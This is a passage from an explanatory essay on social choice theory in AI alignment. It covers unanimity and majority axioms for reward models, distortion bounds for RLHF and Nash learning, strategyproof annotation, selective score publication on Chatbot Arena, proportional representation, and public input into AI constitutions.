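| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers C to B, but B gets the higher score. A differs from B and C mainly in detail, so putting almost all the weight on detail makes two of the three predictions much more confident. B and C have such similar features that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

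Without a limit on the size of the weights, developers could scale them up until every prediction was right. Disagreement among annotators also limits the weights, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If some annotators want more detail and others want less, a large weight on detail leads to confident predictions that some of them contradict.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses an example with six answers, in three near-identical pairs, and two groups of annotators. The groups disagree on 14 of the 15 possible comparisons and agree on one, which the fitted scores reverse. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other loss functions. In the same example, the fitted scores also violate majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the features can produce it.

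A larger reward model does not restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with limits on its parameters. They fix the model's size first and then construct data on which it violates unanimity, so the result does not mean that a very large model will fail on a particular developer's data.

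These proofs also show reversals only between answers that are almost identical. If annotators' values change smoothly with the features, such a reversal harms them very little. A breach of unanimity may therefore be serious in principle but have only minor effects, like the failures of the quota property that Balinski and Young discuss.

Unanimity is also rare when hundreds of annotators judge the same pair. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses them to compare answers. One answer can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, and a reward model that scored the first lower would be hard to defend.

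### Two ways to restore unanimity

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising a reward model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair, which secures majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's preferred answer in each pair, because it treats a preference that 51 per cent share the same as one that everyone shares. Their solution builds a ranking from the top.

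1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. Exclude every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference or that the features cannot produce.
3. Give first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that comes first in some remaining ranking. Fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

This rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It always puts an answer first if a majority of annotators rank it first. It also satisfies a form of monotonicity, in that the top answer stays first if it rises in an annotator's ranking.

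The guarantee requires that the features can reproduce each annotator's ranking. If they can't, step 2 may leave no rankings. The rule uses only the majority's choice on each pair and the unanimous preferences, so developers could estimate these from samples. But running it may require solving a small optimisation problem for every remaining answer at every position, or about two million problems for 2,000 answers. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it trains better chatbots.

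Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard loss and change the data instead. Each comparison has a direction (how the two answers' features differ) and a length (how much they differ). In the table above, the comparisons with A were long and the comparison between B and C was short. If every direction is equally common and every comparison has the same length, a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, provided at least two annotators have different tastes. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but they may have to collect more data to cover the directions evenly.

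Majority consistency still fails with these ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want it. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators want answers to improve in one direction and 49 per cent in another. Majority consistency would require the reward model to follow the larger group completely, and to switch entirely to the other direction if two per cent of annotators changed their minds. A compromise between the two directions may be better.

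### What the axioms cost on real data

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) asked how much a linear reward model must change to satisfy the axioms. They note that Ge and colleagues' published proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.

The method adds a separate correction to each answer's score. Suppose A, B and C have one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward model can rank them only A, B, C or C, B, A, whatever people prefer. Adding a correction of 1.001 to B's score would put B first. The method minimizes the total correction needed to give every preferred answer a lead of at least h, and it drops some majority preferences if they form a cycle.

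For m answers and a lead of h, the total correction needed is at most about h × m²/4, and in some cases at least half that. The lead can be tiny, so the total can be small too. If h is 1/m², the corrections needed add up to no more than a quarter of a point.

A correction helps only with answers already in the data. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second version that chooses feature weights with few violations even when developers discard the corrections. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups of people with different opinions. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four statements. Each trial combined 500 of these elections.

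| Share of preferences reversed | Standard linear fitting | Nasipuri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

Standard fitting reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so this failure also occurs outside contrived examples. It is far less common than the reversal of majority preferences, which a Borda-like rule is bound to produce sometimes. The new method was designed to minimise these violations, so its better figures partly reflect that design. The researchers counted violations among the preferences they had used for fitting, so the table does not show how either method would rank new statements, which is the purpose of a reward model.

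### How much welfare comparisons can hide

In the school choice example with Gita, Hugo and Ines, honest rankings left out how much each child wanted each school. Comparisons of AI answers likewise leave out how much annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose annotators value each answer between 0 and 1.

| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.2 |
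| Average | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in value multiplied by a number η that measures how sharply choices respond to value. If η is 10, the smaller group almost always chooses A, and the larger group chooses B 88 per cent of the time. B wins 53 per cent of all comparisons, so standard training favours B, even though A is worth more than three times as much on average.

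A better analysis of the same data would not help, because the comparisons would be nearly identical if every annotator valued B just 0.01 more than A, and then B would be the right choice. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average of even two annotators' values, however many comparisons it has.

Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion. For each population that could have produced a given set of comparison results, they divide the average value of the best available answer by the average value of what the method delivers. Distortion is the largest of these ratios, and a distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies this measure to AI training. In the next table, o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as η grows.

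| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| The best that any method can guarantee | (½ + o(1))η |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))η |
| RLHF without the penalty for drifting | At least (1 − o(1))η and at most of order η² |

The bounds rise with η because annotators who always choose the answer they prefer reveal nothing about how much they prefer it. When η is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, and it can be exponentially worse when the penalty for drifting is included. If developers do not draw comparison pairs independently from one distribution, RLHF's distortion has no limit.

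Among rules that always choose one answer, the Copeland rule also does well. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland comes close to the best possible result on both common versions of distortion when people choose with some randomness. Developers who keep only majority verdicts may therefore have adopted a better rule by accident.

These bounds assume that each annotator makes one comparison and answers honestly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes an approximately strategyproof way to learn from annotators who might answer dishonestly. When each annotator makes only one comparison, developers cannot tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is sharply divided. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under some conditions on people's preferences, two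 comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases. Asking each annotator more questions may therefore improve welfare more than applying a better rule to the same data.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning is based on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the options instead of choosing one winner. It does not give each answer a single score. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 55 per cent prefer C to A. Even if each annotator has a consistent ranking, the majorities form a cycle, so whichever answer a chatbot gives, a majority would prefer another.

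| Answer | Borda total per 100 annotators | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 57% |
| B | 110 | 14% |
| C | 85 | 29% |

M(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over answers that no other distribution q can beat on average, meaning that the average of M(y, z) is at least zero when p draws y and q draws z. The Borda count ranks B first because B beats C by a wide margin, but the lottery gives B the lowest probability.

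When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the first clone example it chooses A with or without B′, so the 45 annotators who prefer B never get their preferred answer, which raises the question of proportional representation. Exact copies never affect the other answers' chances, but near-copies can still cause sudden changes. If a tiny majority prefers B′ to B and the two are otherwise alike, all of B's probability moves to B′.

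A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to list them and calculate a lottery. Nash learning instead trains the model to win comparisons against its earlier versions. The goal is a model that no other model would beat more than half the time. Developers can add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF. The distortion bound still holds, but it then compares the trained model with the best model that stays equally close to the starting model.

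### From the scores to the answers

The axioms about clones and unanimity apply to the reward model, but people see only what the trained language model writes. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model can have a good property that the language model trained with it lacks.

If training in step 3 reaches its optimum, the probability of answer y is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. If annotators prefer A to B by 55 to 45, the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B.

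| Strength of training, β | Probability of A if the starting model gave A 50% | Probability of A if the starting model gave A 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 10 | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | 98% | 74% |

If A starts with a probability of 5 per cent and β is 10, the chatbot still gives B most of the time, even though the reward model ranks A first. The same could happen if everyone preferred A, because the ranking determines only which answer's probability is multiplied by the larger factor.

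The middle column shows the opposite problem. Strong training turns a modest majority into near-certainty, which researchers call preference collapse. Strong training can also magnify a small error in the reward model, such as one caused by clones.

A reward model can also satisfy an axiom by a margin too small to matter. Nasipuri and colleagues required a minimum lead of 0.00001 in their experiments. With β at 100, a lead that small raises the preferred answer's relative odds by 0.1 per cent.

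## Truthfulness and fairness when everyone shares one AI model

The results on clones and unanimity assume that annotators answer honestly. Deferred acceptance lets families rank schools honestly without hurting their chances, but it gives each child a separate school place. A chatbot's users all share one model, which changes what a rule can guarantee about honesty and fairness.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

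Suppose a rule uses people's rankings to choose one outcome for everyone, at least three outcomes can win, and people may rank the outcomes in any order. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

The Borda count, which standard reward fitting follows, is not a dictatorship, so someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose three annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B claims to rank A last, A falls to 11 points and B wins with 12.

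The theorem does not apply to school assignment because the models assume that a student cares only about her own place. Suppose three students, including Ann, are assigned to three schools with one seat each. There are six possible assignments, and Ann gets each school in two of them. She is indifferent between those two, so she cannot rank the six assignments in just any order. A chatbot's users are not indifferent in this way, because any change to a shared model may matter to all of them.

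Lotteries help only a little. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's preferences or can choose only between two fixed outcomes.

### Averages and medians

The theorem also doesn't apply when people's preferences have a simple enough structure. Suppose five annotators must decide how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each has an ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Then no one can rank both 0 and 10 above 5, so some rankings are impossible.

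| Reports | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth exaggerates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the developers use the average, the fourth annotator can get exactly the level she wants by reporting 10. If they use the median, which is the middle report, she gains nothing by exaggerating. Any report above 4 leaves the median where it is, and a report below 4 can only move it further from her ideal. For the same reason, the annotators below the median can't gain by misreporting, and the third already has the level he wants.

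The median is strategyproof because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, but this also makes it insensitive to minorities with strong preferences. If the last two annotators really wanted 9 and 10, the average would rise to 5.6 but the median would still be 4.

### One strategic annotator

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. In its model, each annotator values an answer at a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows her weights. The developers give her a fixed set of comparisons. She can choose honestly, following her true weights with some random error, or strategically, as if she had different weights. Training is strategyproof if using false weights can never get her a better model on average than honesty would, whatever the other annotators report.

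The paper shows that two recent methods for learning from annotators who disagree are not strategyproof. One estimates each annotator's weights and picks the answers with the highest total value. Suppose Vera cares only about brevity and Theo only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
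| Theo's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Vera's value if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Vera's lie changes the model's answer from A to B, which raises her value from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers Theo's to nothing.

One strategic annotator can do far more damage than this. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, she claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then chooses the answer with this feature, even though that answer benefits her very slightly and is worthless to everyone else. The example depends on the other annotators having preferences so weak that one report at full strength outweighs all of theirs combined. A single annotator would have much less power in a large pool of people who cared about as much as she claimed to.

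### The price of truthfulness

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any such method must in some cases deliver no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and one compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of 99. A dictatorship, which is strategyproof, picks one annotator's favourite, with a total value of about 1. The Borda count would pick the compromise if everyone were honest, but it gives people reasons to lie.

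More data can't remove this loss, because it comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not from errors in estimating preferences. The researchers therefore restrict the problem, much as the bluntness example does. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature separately, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the estimation errors. An annotator's possible gain from lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons would about halve it.

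This guarantee requires developers to be able to set every feature independently. They could probably vary warmth and bluntness independently only within limits, and they could not make an answer both very short and very detailed. When features constrain each other, an annotator might lie about their preference for one to influence another.

The paper also argues that total welfare under the method approaches the maximum as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This holds only if the median weight is close to the average. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so total welfare is highest when the model has the feature. The median is −0.1, so the method removes the feature, however many annotators there are.

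Designers can also train a rule to resist manipulation. They search for the false report that would benefit a participant most, then penalise the rule by the size of that benefit. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search can miss the most beneficial false reports, as researchers have found with auctions. A rule that looks safe in training may therefore still fail against a more thorough search.

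### Tests on kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

The 1/k result describes a worst case, and real disagreements may be milder. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses people's actual choices to estimate how much benefit is lost by ensuring truthfulness. It tests a random dictatorship, in which the system picks a participant at random for each request and decides as she would. Participants have no reason to misreport their preferences, because a person's report matters only when the system picks her, and then she wants it to be accurate. Developers would not need a separate model for each person, since one model that varies its decisions can give each person the same average benefit as the random dictatorship, or come as close to it as developers like.

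The researchers used four datasets of choices between two options. In the first, respondents decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity, 412 Food Rescue, chose which organisation should receive a donation. In the third, 2,387 annotators chose between chatbot answers. The fourth came from Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers measured welfare as the gain over choosing between the two options at random, and compared the random dictatorship with the rule that produces the largest total gain.

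| Choices about | Welfare lost by the random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Share of new choices the model of preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

Ensuring truthfulness sacrificed less of the possible gain where majorities were larger, because a randomly chosen person was then more likely to agree with most of the others. With 2,387 chatbot annotators, a strategyproof rule could lose almost all of the possible gain under the worst-case theorem, but random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences, kept about three-quarters of it.

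The figures depend on how well the researchers estimated each person's preferences. Their model predicted only 60 per cent of new trolley choices, where guessing would get half right, so the 41.8 per cent is much less reliable than the kidney figure. The comparison also treats one person's estimated gain as equal to another's. The researchers checked whether a more flexible model of preferences would change the results. It predicted kidney choices slightly better, but acting on the simpler model's kidney choices would have reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent.

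In the chatbot data, the welfare-maximising rule, standard RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers therefore tested a fourth rule, which maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a chosen floor. It protected everyone, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from meeting the floor for a few people with unusual preferences, so developers who promise such a floor would have to decide how much everyone else should give up for them.

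The study also concludes that standard RLHF is strategyproof if annotators never choose by mistake. This conclusion applies when a model chooses between two answers and picks each as often as annotators do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover votes between two outcomes. If developers instead train the model to give the highest-scoring of many answers, annotators can again gain by ranking a close rival last, as in the Borda example.

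### Who would want to misreport

Neither study measured whether annotators misreport on purpose. Their motive to do so probably depends on their role. Paid annotators may never use the model they help train, so they may care more about working quickly than about steering it. People who rate answers while using a chatbot have a stake in the result, but each rating is one among millions and changes very little unless a group coordinates its ratings. Members of a small public panel have a stronger motive, because each has a noticeable influence and knows what the panel is deciding.

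When the public's votes rank AI products, the companies that make them have the clearest motive to manipulate the result. They can do this by choosing which models to enter, without casting false votes. A hospital has a similar power when it chooses which patients to submit to a kidney exchange. Proofs about honest reporting do not cover these choices.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used in reward fitting. Companies and the press follow the ranking closely.

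In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

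Selective publication raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. The researchers showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

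Arena replied that the first difference was within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent figures. In their summary, testing 10 versions added about 100 points, while in their main text, testing 20 added about 50. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

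New votes correct a lucky score only if the company releases the same model it tested. In April 2025 the site's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the publicly available version to the site.

The study also argued that the largest companies got more data from the site, which helped them train models to do well on it. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence of how people would vote. It also denied favouring large companies,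 saying that any provider could test several versions and that its rules had been public since March 2024.

The operator has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. By April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required the site to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release, and to list retired models publicly. A company that wants a score before releasing its model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time. The policy still allows several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and the site shares private results only with the company that submitted the model.

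The policy adds that a statistical correction keeps scores unbiased no matter how often the site shows each model. This guarantee covers how the site chooses models for its contests, but not which score a company chooses to publish.

### What replaces envy

An allocation is envy-free if no one prefers what someone else received to what they received themselves. When everyone receives the same model, every possible model meets this condition, including one that suits a single user and frustrates the rest. Researchers have therefore turned to proportional representation, which requires that each sufficiently large group have a fair share of influence over the result.

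*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a ranking like Arena's can leave a large group's preferred models out of the top places. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. The standard method ranks the models as the majority does, so the top three include the majority's favourite but are the three models the minority likes least.

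The paper's remedy is a property called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. Here k is 3, and 40 per cent of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c, so the list is not locally stable. If f replaces c, every user's favourite is on the list.

One vote per user can't show whether such a group exists. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, but the share of users who prefer any one model to any other is the same as in the first. Their method therefore asks each user for many more comparisons, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k.

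The method's formal guarantee is weak. For a list of k models, it allows the share of users who prefer an omitted model to be slightly more than 16/k, so it rules out nothing unless the list has more than 16 models. In tests based on Arena data, however, the method did better than its guarantee, while the standard ranking sometimes violated local stability.

### From lists of statements to a single chatbot

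A related line of work represents people's opinions instead of their favourite models. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) studies how to choose a short list of statements, or slate, that represents a population. Its axiom, balanced justified representation, assigns each person to one statement on the slate, with an equal number of people per statement. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20. The slate fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at, say, 8 out of 10 or higher, but each rates their assigned statement below 8.

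Requiring each statement to represent the same number of people prevents a small group from taking up too much of the slate. If 90 people support a proposal and 10 oppose it, a slate with one statement for each side gives everyone a statement they agree with but makes opinion look evenly divided. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up that allows statements of different lengths, requires the space given to an opinion to reflect how many people hold it.

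A chatbot that always gives the same answer is like a slate with one statement. The axiom then protects only a group that includes everyone, so it gives minorities no guarantee. To represent more than one group, the chatbot has to describe several views in one answer or give different answers in different conversations.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. When one answer wins a majority against each of the others, Nash learning always gives that answer. The paper instead requires each answer's probability to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of annotators who rank it first. A random dictatorship would match those shares exactly, but the shares can't be determined from ordinary comparison data.

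The comparison data limit how many annotators can rank an answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it in every comparison, so the share of annotators who do so can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate against any rival. If an answer wins 70 per cent of the time against one rival and 30 per cent against another, at most 30 per cent of annotators rank it first. Kim and colleagues use all such limits to work out which populations could have produced the data, then choose probabilities that suit those populations.

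They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting. If a group makes up a share w of annotators, no false report can raise its favourite answer's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. If both are one half, a group of 20 per cent can reach at most 60 per cent. If γ₁ is 1, the same group can reach only 20 per cent. This limit is weaker than strategyproofness, since a group may still gain by lying, but it prevents a minority from taking full control of the model.

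Proportionality does not suit every question. If 10 per cent of annotators hold a false belief about medicine, a chatbot should not repeat it in a tenth of its answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: standing in for the developers, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Proportional representation makes most sense for the last role. The paper recommends that developers divide annotation into separate questions and treat each according to the role annotators play in it.

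### Public input at AI laboratories

AI companies have consulted the public, but mostly about written principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model to follow, and trained a model on it. The new model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about equally capable.

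Participants fell into two broad opinion groups, and the team favoured statements that both groups supported. This is almost the opposite of proportional representation, because either group could in effect block a principle that only the other supported. The procedure suits a document that everyone should be able to accept, but it does not settle what the model should do where the groups disagree.

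OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The results were not binding, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

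Companies still write the governing documents themselves, as Anthropic did with the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026. A company has good reasons to keep this control, since it is responsible for the model's safety and a panel of 1,000 people may not foresee how principles interact. But none of these procedures guarantees a group influence in proportion to its size, and the public cannot check how far the company followed its advice. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution doesn't avoid the problem of aggregation. Its writers have to combine different views about which principles to include, and someone has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

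### Whether preferences are the right input

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to aggregating preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a preference is a poor summary of what a person values. People often form preferences on the spot from several values, and may have no settled way to trade one value off against another. A choice between two answers also does not record the reasons behind it. The researchers propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those standards.

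Evidence from annotation supports part of this objection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human judgments about AI answers and found that people's inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out in a large group as random errors tend to. A strategyproof rule would not correct them, because these annotators may be answering as honestly as they can.

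*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) contains much of a reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, which appeared a few months later. Social choice theory can work with approvals, ratings or judgments about principles, as well as preferences between pairs of answers. Whatever form the input takes, someone has to decide whom to ask and how to combine what they say.

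This reply makes a convincing case that aggregation is needed, but it does not show that current annotation data are worth aggregating. Agreed standards would reduce the problem where people actually agree. Elsewhere, people would disagree about the standards instead of the answers, and would have an incentive to misreport their views on the standards. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a panel voting on three draft constitutions just as it does to annotators ranking three answers.
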